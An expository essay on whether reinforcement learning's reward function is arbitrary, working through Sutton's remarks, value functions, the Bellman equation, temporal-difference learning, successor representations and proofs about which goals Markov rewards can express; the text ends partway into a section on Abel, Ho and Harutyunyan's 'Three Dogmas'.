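# Is the reward function in reinforcement learning an arbitrary choice, and what follows for an agent's goals?

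## The claim and the terms it uses

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number it receives after each action. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is one of the field's founders and received the 2024 Turing Award for his work on it. In the September 2025 podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him what the reward function (the rule that produces those numbers) would be for a general agent at human level, and whether it would be to predict the world or to have some specific effect on it. "The reward function is arbitrary," Sutton answered. He said that in chess the reward is for winning the game, for a squirrel it may have to do with getting nuts, and for animals in general it is for avoiding pain and acquiring pleasure. He added that the reward function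 should also include a component for the agent's growing understanding of its environment, which he called a sort of intrinsic motivation.

The answer seems at odds with the standard textbook, which Sutton wrote with Andrew Barto and in which the reward defines the goal. If the reward is arbitrary and defines the goal, then goals seem arbitrary too. Whether that follows depends on what each of these words means, and "arbitrary" is the least clear of them.

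### The basic vocabulary

Suppose a woman is standing at a bus stop on her way home from work. She is the agent, the one who learns and decides. The environment is everything she deals with, including the street, the buses and the weather. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, and by that rule even her legs belong to it. The state is her situation as far as it affects the decision (at the stop, on the bus, home). Her actions are to wait or to walk. Time passes in ten-minute steps, and after each action the environment returns a new state and a reward. The reward is −1 for every step she spends getting home, as in Sutton and Barto's example of a robot learning to escape a maze.

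A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state, such as "always wait" or "always walk". Suppose walking takes four steps. If she waits, the bus comes during any given step with probability one half, and the ride takes one more step. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment onward. Walking always has a return of −4, while waiting has a return of −2 if the bus comes during the first step and −5 if it comes during the fourth. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state. She waits two steps on average and rides for one, so waiting is the better policy, because the value of standing at the stop is −3 if she waits and −4 if she walks.

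Someone chose the reward of −1. Once that reward is in place, the street and the buses determine the value of every policy, including the −3, and she can be wrong about that value.

In symbols, Sutton and Barto write the return after time t as

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

and the value of a state s under a policy π as

v_π(s) = E_π[G_t | S_t = s],

where E_π is the average over everything that can happen while the agent follows π. The symbol γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward. The bus example used γ = 1, so that delay made no difference. With γ = 0.9 the next reward counts in full, the one after it at 0.9 and the one after that at 0.81. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end: a reward of +1 at every step for ever adds up to infinity without it, and to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 with it.

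The discount factor also affects what counts as good behaviour. At γ = 0 only the next reward matters, and the woman at the stop gets −1 whether she waits or walks, so she has no reason to prefer the bus. A reward function alone therefore does not define the task. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, defines a reinforcement learning problem by an environment, its reward signal and a way of combining the rewards, such as a discounted sum or an average per step.

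The standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions and the probabilities of each next state and reward given the current state and action. Those probabilities do not depend on anything earlier. In the example, the chance of a bus depends on her being at the stop and waiting, not on how long she has stood there. Real buses run to timetables, which breaks this condition, but including the minutes already waited in the state restores it. Sutton and Barto therefore treat the condition as a restriction on the state, which must include everything from the past that makes a difference to the future.

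If the street stays the same but the reward becomes −1 for paying a fare and 0 for everything else, walking has a value of 0 and waiting has a value of −1, so walking is the better policy. The same mathematics applies whether the commuter wants to save money or time.

### Reward and value in the textbook

Sutton and Barto call rewards "in a sense primary" and values secondary, because values are predictions of rewards. But values come first when an agent makes decisions. It should choose the action that leads to the state of highest value, even if another action gives more immediate reward, because that brings in the most reward over the long run.

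One of their examples shows the difference between reward and value. An agent moves at random on a five-by-five grid, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of −1 whenever it bumps into the edge. Any move from square A gives a reward of +10 and takes the agent to the bottom row. Any move from square B gives +5 and takes it to the middle of the grid. The value of A is 8.8, less than its immediate reward, because an agent on the bottom row is likely to bump into the edge. The value of B is 5.3, more than its immediate reward, because an agent in the middle has a fair chance of reaching A or B again.

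Rewards come more or less directly from the environment, but the agent has to estimate values, and keep re-estimating them, from what it observes over its whole life. Sutton and Barto consider the central role of value estimation arguably the most important thing researchers have learned about reinforcement learning in sixty years.

"Given" here means given to the agent. An animal's brain computes its rewards inside its body, but the textbook still counts that computation as part of the environment, because it defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily. A reward function can therefore be an engineer's choice and still be fixed for the agent. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, a report on a 2023 conference session with Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas, records the same point about people, that someone who likes pizza cannot simply decide to dislike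 it.

In their textbook, Sutton and Barto write, "A reward signal defines the goal of a reinforcement learning problem." Strictly, this describes the goal of the problem, which, like the goal of a crossword, is the same whoever tries to solve it. Sutton and Barto also write of the agent's goal, without keeping the two separate, but whether a trained agent takes the reward as its own goal is a different and partly empirical question.

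### Terminal and instrumental goals

The distinction between reward and value is close to an everyday one between terminal goals, which are wanted for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which are wanted only as a means. Sutton and Barto describe a man called Phil who, while making breakfast, grasps a spoon to eat cereal and eats cereal to get nourishment. Reward corresponds to the terminal goal, and states with high value are worth reaching on the way to it.

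Sutton himself applies the scheme to chess. He told Patel that the long-term goal is to win, and that taking an opponent's piece raises the player's prediction of winning. That rise reinforces the move, although the capture has earned no reward. In an earlier conversation, AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), he applied the idea to ordinary life. People say they want money, a big car, a house and good relationships, and they think of these as separate goals. Sutton sees them as strategies for getting one thing, reward.

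The match is only approximate. Value includes the immediate reward as well as the rewards that follow, so it is not purely instrumental. The value of 8.8 at square A, for example, comes mostly from the immediate reward of 10. A high-value state is also not always a means to anything. When the commuter sees the bus turn the corner, the value of her state rises because her prospects have improved, but seeing the bus did not make it come.

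Reward is also a poor fit for what people mean by a terminal goal. The commuter wants to be home, but her reward function gives her no reward for being there. Her penalties just stop when she arrives. Quite different reward functions can also represent the same goal, as in the textbook's example of balancing a pole on a moving cart. A designer can give a reward of +1 for every step without a fall, or give −1 at each fall and 0 otherwise, with future rewards discounted. Either way, the best policy keeps the pole up as long as possible.

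Finally, a goal that is terminal inside the problem may be a means for whoever set the problem. An engineer picks a reward function to get something done, and Sutton and Barto similarly say of evolution that the brain's reward signals suited the challenges our ancestors faced in passing on their genes. The designer's objective, meaning what a person or process picked the reward function to achieve through the agent, can therefore differ from the reward.

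Sutton's squirrel example shows how easily the same thing can be treated as an end or as a means. In the 2025 interview, the squirrel's reward perhaps has to do with nuts. In the paper he wrote with Silver and colleagues, the reward is satiation, and the squirrel finds, buries and remembers nuts to avoid hunger. The paper also lists survival time, absence of pain and reproductive success as rewards a squirrel might maximise. Sutton presents these as illustrations, not as findings about squirrels. He told AIhub that, in the case of people, "we don't know what our rewards are".

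### Three readings of "arbitrary"

The sentence "the reward function is arbitrary" can mean at least three things.

1. The theory accepts any reward function.
2. No fact makes one reward function right and another wrong.
3. Any reward function would serve as well as another.

Reading 1 is true almost by definition. Return, value and optimal policy are all well defined for any rule that turns states and actions into numbers, as long as the sums stay finite. The rule could reward saving time, saving fares or losing at chess. Under this reading, every reward function defines a problem. Sutton's better-known reward hypothesis is roughly the converse, that every goal can be expressed as a reward function, and it is far more contestable.

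This is also the natural reading of Sutton's answer. Patel asked for the reward function of a general agent, as if there were only one, and Sutton gave a different reward for each kind of agent.

Reading 2 is a philosophical claim. Sutton did not make it in that answer, but other passages of the interview lean towards it. He told Patel that in reinforcement learning the right thing to do is the thing that gets you reward, and that without a goal there is no sense of better or worse. If rewards set the standard for actions, the theory has no further standard by which to judge the rewards. This limit on the theory does not show that no reward is better than another, just as a tax program that accepts any rate does not show that no rate is fairer than another. Late in the interview, when Patel suggested giving AI systems prosocial values, Sutton asked whether there are universal values that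 everyone can agree on. His question was about agreement, which people can fail to reach even where there is a fact to agree on.

Reading 2 is only interesting for goals that serve no further purpose. When a designer wants something definite, it is a matter of fact whether a reward function fits that aim. For example, rewarding a chess program for losing is a mistake if the designer wants it to win.

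Reading 3 is false as it stands. If an agent receives the same reward c at every step of an endless task, whatever it does, every policy has the value c/(1 − γ) and the agent has nothing to learn. Sutton does not hold this reading either. Later in the same answer he recommended something the reward should include, and his textbook calls the design of the reward signal a critical part of any application.

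In a narrower version of the claim, Silver and colleagues suggest that the choice of reward signal may matter little to whether intelligence emerges. They imagine an agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. To do this well, they argue, it might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, or build a corporation. This thought experiment concerns only whether a reward can produce general abilities in a rich environment. Someone who wanted a clean kitchen would have no use for the pebble-collecting agent, however intelligent it was. Vamplew and colleagues (2022) argue in a reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, that even if a single-number reward can produce intelligent behaviour, it is not enough for AI that is aligned with human interests.

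Much of the argument over Sutton's remark comes from confusing these readings. A listener who moves from reading 1 to reading 2 will conclude that no goal could ever be mistaken, which the mathematics does not support. A critic who hears reading 3 will cite agents that went wrong because someone chose their rewards badly. Such cases are real, and Sutton's textbook warns of them, but they do not contradict reading 1, because a badly chosen reward function still poses a well-defined problem. An agent that solves that problem may do something nobody wanted.

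## How an agent works out values from a given reward

Suppose an agent starts in state A. It can take a snack, which gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode (one complete run of the task), or move to state B for a reward of 0. From B, its only move gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. The task's designer chose the rewards and the discount factor, but the agent has to work out the value of A.

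The quickest way is to start from the end. At B only the final reward is left, so B is worth 10. Going on from A gives a reward of 0 now and leads to B one step later, so going on is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The snack is worth 5, so the agent should go on, and the optimal value of A is 9.

If the final reward is cut from 10 to 4, B is worth 4 and going on from A is worth 3.6, so taking the snack, worth 5, becomes the best action at A. The values of both states also change, even though the world is the same, with A still leading to B and B to the end. The snack is the better choice whenever the final reward is below about 5.56 (5 divided by 0.9).

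### The Bellman equation

Working backwards like this relies on a relation that holds in every Markov decision process. The return from any moment is the next reward plus the discounted return from the moment after it, so G_t = R_{t+1} + γG_{t+1}. Taking the average of both sides gives the Bellman equation:

v_π(s) = E_π[R_{t+1} + γv_π(S_{t+1}) | S_t = s]

Here S_{t+1} is the next state. In words, a state is worth the reward the agent expects next plus the discounted value of wherever it expects to be. For optimal values, written v*, the agent takes the best action a instead of averaging over the policy's actions:

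v*(s) = max_a E[R_{t+1} + γv*(S_{t+1}) | S_t = s, A_t = a]

At A this is the larger of 5 and 0.9 × 10.

The equation also shortens the calculation in the bus example, which would otherwise take an infinite sum over every number of steps the commuter might wait. Each step of waiting gives a reward of −1, and after it she is equally likely to be on the bus, with a value of −1, or still at the stop, with the value v that she started with. So v = −1 + ½(−1) + ½v, which gives v = −3.

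The mathematician Richard Bellman and others developed this approach in the 1950s for optimal control, which means steering a machine or process as well as possible over time. Sutton and Barto note that this work mostly did not involve learning, because it assumed that the rules of the system were already known. With known rules, a computer can start from any guess at the values, put it into the right-hand side of the equation for v*, and use the result as its next guess. Murphy (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* that this works because the equation has only one solution and each round multiplies the largest error by γ or less. With γ = 0.9, the error shrinks by at least a tenth every round. Two people who start from very different guesses will therefore end up with the same values, as long as they agree on the task.

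### Temporal-difference learning

An agent usually does not know the rules of its environment. It can still estimate values by following its policy through many episodes and averaging the returns, but then it learns nothing until each episode ends. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) illustrates an alternative with a weather forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. On Monday he gives a 50% chance of rain, and on Tuesday 75%. The conventional method waits until Saturday to correct all the week's forecasts. On Tuesday, temporal-difference (TD) learning already moves the forecast for days like Monday toward 75%, because Tuesday's forecast draws on more evidence.

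For values, the update is

V(S_t) ← V(S_t) + α[R_{t+1} + γV(S_{t+1}) − V(S_t)]

The capital V is the agent's current estimate, as opposed to the true value v. The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old estimate. The step size α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves. The expression in square brackets is the TD error. It is the difference between the old estimate and a new one, which includes the reward the agent just received and its estimate for the state it just reached.

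Suppose the agent starts with estimates of 0 for A and B, uses α = 0.5, and goes on from A every time. On the first run it moves from A to B and receives 0. Its estimate for B is still 0, so the TD error is 0 and the estimate for A stays where it is. It then moves from B to the end and receives 10. The error is 10, and the estimate for B rises by half of that, to 5. On the second run, the move from A to B gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for A rises to 2.25. Continuing in this way gives:

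| After run | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| 5 | 7.31 | 9.69 |
| True value | 9 | 10 |

The late reward reaches A only through B. In a longer chain, it moves back about one state per episode. Murphy gives the example of a corridor of three squares with a reward of 1 at the far end, using a related method with a step size of 1. The square next to the goal gets its value of 1 in the first episode, the square before it gets 0.9 in the second, and the first square gets 0.81 in the third.

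The table also shows how an agent can stay wrong about a value. After the first run, its estimate for going on is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which is less than the 5 it would get for the snack. If it always chose what looked best, it would take the snack from then on and never return to B to correct its estimate. Agents therefore need to explore, which means sometimes choosing an action that looks worse. Sutton and Barto's example program, which learns tic-tac-toe, usually makes the move it rates highest but occasionally picks another at random.

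Sutton's example of capturing a chess piece works the same way. Suppose that winning gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0, and γ = 1, so that the value of a position is the probability of winning from it. A player who rates a position at 0.5 takes a knight and rates the new position at 0.7. The reward is 0, but the TD error is 0 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and this increase reinforces the capture. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals secondary reinforcement. Sutton gave this example when Patel asked how an agent could learn to build a start-up whose payoff might come only after ten years. He answered that each sign of progress raises the founder's prediction of success, and that this increase reinforces the steps that led to it.

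The rise in value after a capture is not part of the reward function, although designers can deliberately add such differences to the reward, as in potential-based shaping. If capturing a knight turns out to be a trap, and positions with the extra knight keep ending in defeat, the player's estimates for those positions fall, because the reward includes nothing for having a knight. Sutton told Patel he was impressed that AlphaZero, which taught itself chess by playing against itself, would give up pieces for a better position and stay patient for a long time afterwards.

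This method is not specific to rewards. Sutton's 1988 paper presents it as a way to predict any event, using the example of a forecaster who predicts whether it will rain and has no preference either way.

### Separating the reward from the world

For a fixed policy, a little algebra separates the chosen part of a value from the learned part. Let V be the list of state values, r the list of rewards the agent expects on leaving each state, and P the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy. The Bellman equation for all states at once is V = r + γPV. Solving it for V gives

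V = (I − γP)⁻¹r

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the exponent −1 means the inverse of a matrix.

Take the policy of always going on. A leads to B with probability 1, and B leads to the end, which the table can leave out because nothing follows it. With A in the first row and column and B in the second:

P = [0, 1; 0, 0]

I − γP = [1, −0.9; 0, 1]

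(I − γP)⁻¹ = [1, 0.9; 0, 1]

The semicolon separates the rows. The rewards are r = (0, 10), so the value of A is 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the value of B is 0 × 0 + 1 × 10 = 10. If the final reward drops to 4, r becomes (0, 4) and the same matrix gives values of 3.6 for A and 4 for B.

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced this matrix as the successor representation. It equals I + γP + γ²P² + …, and each entry is the number of times the agent can expect to be in one state after starting from another, with later visits discounted. In the first row, for example, an agent starting at A counts 1 for being there now and 0.9 for being at B one step later. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) describes the matrix as the dynamics of the environment and r as the goals. The designer chooses the rewards in r, and the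 agent discovers the values by multiplying the matrix it has learned from the world by r.

An agent can learn the matrix even in a world where every reward is 0. It uses the same TD update, but counts visits to a state instead of rewards. With the same step size and a starting estimate of 0, its estimates of the two entries for B would be the numbers in the table above divided by ten: 0 and 0.5 after the first run, 0.225 and 0.75 after the second, and eventually 0.9 and 1. Sutton similarly told Patel that an agent learns its model of what its actions lead to by doing things and seeing what happens, and that reward is a small though crucial part of that model.

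In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) tested this separation in simulated mazes based on experiments by the psychologist Edward Tolman. An agent first explored a maze without rewards at random and learned the successor representation. The researchers then repeatedly placed it directly at a rewarded location, without letting it travel there from anywhere else. When they returned it to the start, its values immediately gave the shortest path to the reward. A comparison agent that learned values directly by TD had learned nothing about the route and would have had to explore again.

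A second simulation changed the maze instead of the reward. After the agent had learned a route, a barrier blocked that route, and the agent experienced the barrier only from the square beside it. Back at the start, the agent still headed for the barrier. The successor representation stores totals over the whole future, so a change in one step leaves all the totals for earlier squares out of date until the agent travels through them again. An agent that stored the individual steps and recalculated its values from them took a detour.

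### Where the separation is incomplete

The algebra is exact, but the matrix depends on the policy and the discount factor as well as on the world. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect of the policy with a small maze. The expected discounted number of visits to a certain square is 0.16 under a random policy and 0.66 under the best policy for reaching a goal, although the walls are in the same places.

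In the snack example, an agent that always takes the snack never reaches B from A. Its P contains only zeros, its successor representation is the identity matrix, and its r is (5, 10), so the value of A is 5. Even r has changed, although the reward function is the same, because r lists the rewards the agent expects to collect, and those depend on what it does.

The dependence on the policy matters when the reward changes. If the final reward drops to 4, the matrix for going on gives A a value of 3.6, which is correct for an agent that keeps going on, but the optimal value is now 5. The best policy may change when the reward does, and *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) points out that the successor representation alone does not straightforwardly determine how. Carvalho and colleagues call the recalculated values a good first guess. They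 also describe a partial remedy: the agent stores predictions for several policies and, when the reward changes, picks the action that scores highest under any of them. An agent that had stored both matrices would compare 3.6 with 5 and take the snack. It would do at least as well as with any policy it had stored, but it could still miss a better one that it had never tried.

The chosen reward therefore also affects the learned part indirectly. It influences which policy the agent adopts, and the policy determines which parts of the world the agent visits and learns about.

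### What a value depends on

A state's value therefore depends on the reward, the policy, the discount factor and the environment. The value of A is 9 for an agent that goes on, 5 for one that takes the snack, and 7 for one that tosses a coin between them. Once all four factors are fixed, so is the value, and nobody can choose a different one.

The environment includes other players. Sutton and Barto's tic-tac-toe program learns its chances of winning against one particular opponent, who makes mistakes. A player using the classical minimax strategy assumes that the opponent always finds the best reply, so it would never enter a position from which it could lose, even if this opponent always lost from there. The program would learn to head for that position. The rules and the worth of winning are the same for the program and the minimax player, but they evaluate the position against different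 opponents.

The discount factor is usually another choice, although it looks like a fact about time. Murphy writes that the designer chooses it, just like the reward function, and that it has to reflect the behaviour the designer wants. In his corridor, an agent on the middle square can step towards the goal or away from it. With γ = 1, both actions are worth 1, because the agent can still turn round and reach the goal later. With γ = 0.9, stepping towards the goal is worth 0.9 and stepping away is worth 0.73, so the agent does better by heading straight for the goal. In the snack example, any γ below 0.5 makes the snack the better option, even when the final reward is 10.

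Designers sometimes choose the discount factor for reasons unrelated to what they want. Murphy describes an agent for Atari video games called BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") whose discount factor rises from 0.97 to 0.997 during training. If the reward were 1 at every step forever, that change alone would raise the value of a state from about 33 to about 333. The designers raised the discount factor to encourage longer-term planning once training was under way, not because they had come to care more about the future of the game. The values such an agent learns therefore depend partly on a number that its designers change for convenience.

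### Estimates that go wrong, and agents without any

Even with all four things fixed, an agent may not find the values. If it keeps a table with a separate estimate for each state, TD learning converges to the correct values under suitable conditions, for example if the agent keeps visiting every state and gradually reduces its step size. But most interesting problems have too many states for a table. Backgammon has about 10²⁰, so a program that learns it needs function approximation, which means calculating values from a limited set of adjustable numbers, such as neural network weights. Correcting the estimate for one state then changes the estimates for others.

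This can go badly wrong, as in Baird's counterexample, which Murphy describes. The example has seven states and two actions, and every reward is 0. Every value is therefore 0, which the learner could represent exactly by setting all its weights to 0. The learner tries to evaluate the policy of always taking one of the actions, but it learns from the behaviour of an agent that takes that action only one time in seven. Under TD updates, the weights grow without limit. The learner calculates its targets from the same estimates it is correcting, so errors can compound.

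Learning can diverge when a method combines function approximation, learning from its own estimates, and learning about a policy other than the one that produced the data. Researchers call this combination the deadly triad. A common remedy is to calculate the targets with an older, frozen copy of the network. Murphy also describes a 2024 proof that TD learning with a neural network converges, even with all three ingredients present, if the network is wide enough and its design keeps its inputs and final weights within bounds. The danger therefore depends on the method, and no longer looks unavoidable with neural networks.

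Estimates can also be consistently too high. Suppose that one option ends the episode with a reward of 0, while another leads to a choice among many actions whose rewards vary randomly around an average of −0.1. After a few tries, some of those actions will have positive estimates by luck. An agent that uses the highest estimate as the value of the second option will overestimate it, and so may prefer it even though it is worse on average. Double Q-learning corrects for this by keeping two sets of estimates, using one to pick the action and the other to estimate its value.

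Some agents do not estimate values. Sutton and Barto treat value estimation as central, but they say it is not strictly necessary. Evolutionary methods try out many policies, keep those that collect the most reward, vary them at random and repeat. Their drawback is that they ignore what happens within each game. If a tic-tac-toe policy wins, it gets credit for all its moves, including moves it never made. Policy-gradient methods also adjust a policy directly. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, makes each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. At A, an agent trained this way could learn to go on almost every time, because going on brings a return of 9 and the snack only 5. The value of A under its policy would then be close to 9, but the agent would have no estimate of that value.

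## Which goals a reward function can express

Any reward function sets an agent a problem, even if nobody wants that problem solved. The reward hypothesis is the converse claim that every goal can be expressed as a reward function. Taha dates it to 2004, when Sutton proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step. If he is right, someone who wants a driverless taxi to be safe, punctual and cheap to run can combine all three aims in that number.

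Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what a goal is. It is nearly trivial if a goal is just a way of behaving. If a goal is a set of preferences about everything that might happen, the hypothesis holds only for some preferences, and researchers have worked out which ones.

### Reward and intelligence

The "reward is enough" hypothesis sounds similar but is about intelligence. Silver and colleagues propose that maximizing reward is enough to produce most, if not all, of the abilities studied in natural and artificial intelligence. The usual alternative explains each ability by its own goal, such as labelling parts of speech for language or picking out objects for perception.

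Either hypothesis could be true without the other. The pebble-collecting agent might become intelligent even if many human goals had no reward function. Reward might also express every goal perfectly but be too poor a signal for an agent to learn much from. The reward hypothesis still matters for building AI, as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. If he was right and reward can express every goal, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

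In *Reward is not enough*, one of several objections to "Reward is enough", Glukhov (2022) argues that reward maximization cannot explain knowledge, perception or language. He traces the idea to *Homo economicus*, the self-interested person of economic models, and finds that it overlaps substantially with radical behaviourism in psychology. Its links to these doubtful theories are a reason for caution, but they do not make the hypothesis false.

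Vamplew and colleagues, in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that a single-number reward could produce knowledge, learning and imitation. They doubt that it could produce the full human use of language, because a speaker often has conflicting aims, such as persuading someone now and keeping their trust for later. But a single reward can balance these aims if losing someone's trust reduces the speaker's future reward, because the value of a persuasive lie then includes that loss. Their stronger argument concerns what a single number can express.

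### Rewarding one policy

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob, who maximizes reward. Alice first decides what she wants Bob to do and then looks for a reward function that will get him to do it. She is limited to Markov reward functions, which depend only on the latest state, action and next state.

Suppose she wants Bob to follow a particular policy. She can give him +1 whenever he takes the policy's action and −1 for anything else. With γ = 0.9, following the policy forever gives Bob a return of 10, and each departure lowers that return by 2, discounted by how late it comes. The policy is therefore optimal. Another policy may also be optimal if it differs only in states that Bob never reaches, but he would behave the same way under either.

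If a task is defined only by its best policy, reward can express any task whose policy assigns one action to each state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call the problem "rather trivial" on this definition. The method for constructing such a reward is also of little use. To apply it to chess, Alice would already need to know the right move in every position, leaving Bob nothing to discover.

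The recipe also treats all mistakes alike. Abel and colleagues describe a small grid with a goal square and a fire. The instruction to reach the goal as fast as possible identifies the best policy, but it does not distinguish an agent that idles at the start from one that walks into the fire. Skalse and Abate consider such distinctions essential because an agent in a complex environment will rarely find the best policy, so the reward function also has to rank the imperfect ones properly.

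### Rewarding several policies

Now suppose that Alice would accept more than one policy. Every morning Bob puts on a left sock and then a right sock, each either red or blue, and Alice only cares that they match. There are two states, left foot and right foot, and the right foot follows the left whichever colour he picks. Of the four possible policies, Alice accepts only red-red and blue-blue.

A Markov reward function can pay Bob for the colour he puts on each foot, but what it pays for the right foot cannot depend on what is already on the left. Let L(red) and L(blue) be the rewards for the left foot, and R(red) and R(blue) the rewards for the right. Putting on colour x and then colour y has a value of L(x) + γR(y). Alice needs red-red to beat red-blue:

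L(red) + γR(red) > L(red) + γR(blue), so R(red) > R(blue).

She also needs blue-blue to beat blue-red:

L(blue) + γR(blue) > L(blue) + γR(red), so R(blue) > R(red).

No numbers satisfy both conditions, whatever the discount factor. Alice can pay Bob to wear red or to wear blue, but not to match.

Abel and colleagues prove their main theorem with a variant of this example in which the acceptable policies choose different actions in the two states. The theorem covers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For each kind, there is a task in some environment that no Markov reward function can express.

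This result holds for some environments, not all. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates it as if every finite environment had a set of acceptable policies that no reward function can express. That is too strong, because in an environment with only one state, Alice can always give a reward of 1 for the acceptable actions and 0 for the rest.

Still, inexpressible tasks occur even among randomly chosen ones. Abel and colleagues tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies at each experimental setting, using small environments, most with four states and three actions. At nearly every setting, some sets had no reward function that expressed them. Sets whose policies differed more from one another were less likely to have one.

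As with the successor representation, the value of a policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, so requiring a good policy to have a higher value than a bad one gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard technique, can then quickly find rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or show that none exist.

Alice can also solve the problem by changing the state. If the state "right foot" includes the colour of the left sock, she can give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Sutton and Barto's rule was that the state must include everything from the past that makes a difference to the future. The sock example extends this rule to goals, since the left sock's colour doesn't affect what can happen next and matters only because Alice wants the socks to match.

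### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences instead of policies. They define a history as a finite sequence of observations and actions. A lottery gives different histories with different probabilities, and a goal is an ordering of histories and lotteries from worse to better. This definition does not mention any particular environment, because the environment only limits which histories an agent can bring about. They ask when a reward function, together with a discount that may vary from step to step, puts all the lotteries in the same order as the preferences do.

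A reward function can express goals that meet five conditions, or axioms. Four of them come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work in the 1940s on choices under risk.

*Completeness* requires that, for any two lotteries, Alice prefers one or is indifferent between them. She may be equally happy with an apple and a banana, but she must be able to compare them.

*Transitivity* requires that if she likes an apple at least as much as a banana, and a banana at least as much as chocolate, she likes an apple at least as much as chocolate. No reward function could represent circular preferences, because numbers cannot be ordered in a circle.

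*Independence.* Two coins are weighted the same way, and both give chocolate on tails. On heads, one gives an apple and the other a banana. If Alice prefers apples to bananas, she must prefer the apple coin, however unlikely heads is, because the coins differ only in what they give on heads.

*Continuity* requires that, if she prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, there is some probability at which a gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana. This rules out outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than others.

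Bowling and colleagues added the condition of *temporal γ-indifference* themselves. It requires that putting the same step before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, which may depend on the step but not on the histories. Suppose Alice prefers a holiday to a dental appointment by 10 units. If each comes after the same week of waiting, and γ for that week is 0.9, she must prefer the holiday by 9 units.

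Units are only a convenience, because we can state the same condition with lotteries. Suppose γ = 1, a fair coin decides whether Alice gets the holiday or the dentist, and a week's wait must come before one of them. The condition requires that she not care which one the wait delays. For other values of γ, the coin is weighted.

Waiting can therefore weaken or erase a preference, but not reverse it. Alice's wish for matching socks breaks this condition, because she prefers a red right sock after a red left sock and a blue right sock after a blue left sock.

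### How much choice the preferences leave

Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five conditions if and only if there is a Markov reward function, with a discount for each step, whose expected returns rank the lotteries in the same order. They also published a formal version in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

The proof that such a reward function exists is short. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already shown that the first four conditions give every history a utility, a number whose expected value ranks the lotteries. Only the zero and the unit of the scale are free, as with temperature. Bowling and colleagues give the empty history a utility of 0, and they define the reward r(t) for a step t as the utility of the history that contains only that step. Applying temporal γ-indifference to a history h and the empty history then gives

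u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The Bellman equation is based on this relation between a return and the next reward. Without the fifth condition, the utilities would still exist, but the reward for a step could depend on everything that came before it. An agent would then need to remember its whole past to calculate that reward.

The theorem also implies that Alice's preferences determine the discount. They determine the rewards too, except that she may multiply them all by the same positive number. Suppose she sets the reward for an apple at 10. If she is indifferent between a banana for certain and a 70% chance of an apple, the reward for a banana has to be 7. If a week's wait is neither good nor bad in itself, and she is indifferent between an apple after a week and a 90% chance of an apple now, γ for the week has to be 0.9. If she had set the reward for an apple at 100, the reward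 for a banana would have to be 70, and γ would still be 0.9.

So Alice's preferences over histories almost completely determine the reward function, and her freedom is in what she prefers. The five conditions require her preferences to fit together but not to have any particular content, so someone who always prefers losing at chess can satisfy all five. This leaves open whether such a preference could be a mistake.

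Two reward functions can produce the same best behaviour in one environment without ranking every history alike, so the example of the pole on the cart is consistent with this near-uniqueness. A reward of +1 for each step without a fall and a reward of −1 for each fall lead to the same best policy there, but only the first ranks ten steps without a fall above five. The second gives both histories a value of 0.

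Psychologists, most famously Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, have found that people's choices often violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that having a goal is different from pursuing it well. Their theorem assumes that people can express their goals rationally, even if they then act irrationally. This defends the theorem but makes the reward hypothesis conditional on that assumption. The serious challenges come from goals that seem reasonable but violate one of the conditions.

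### Goals without a common measure

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticise three assumptions that they find throughout the field. They would abandon the habit of modelling environments in detail but not agents, and the view of learning as a search that stops once the agent has found a solution. They would keep the third assumption, the reward hypothesis, but handle it with more care. They point out that it began as a way to organise thinking about goals and hardly deserves to be called a dogma.

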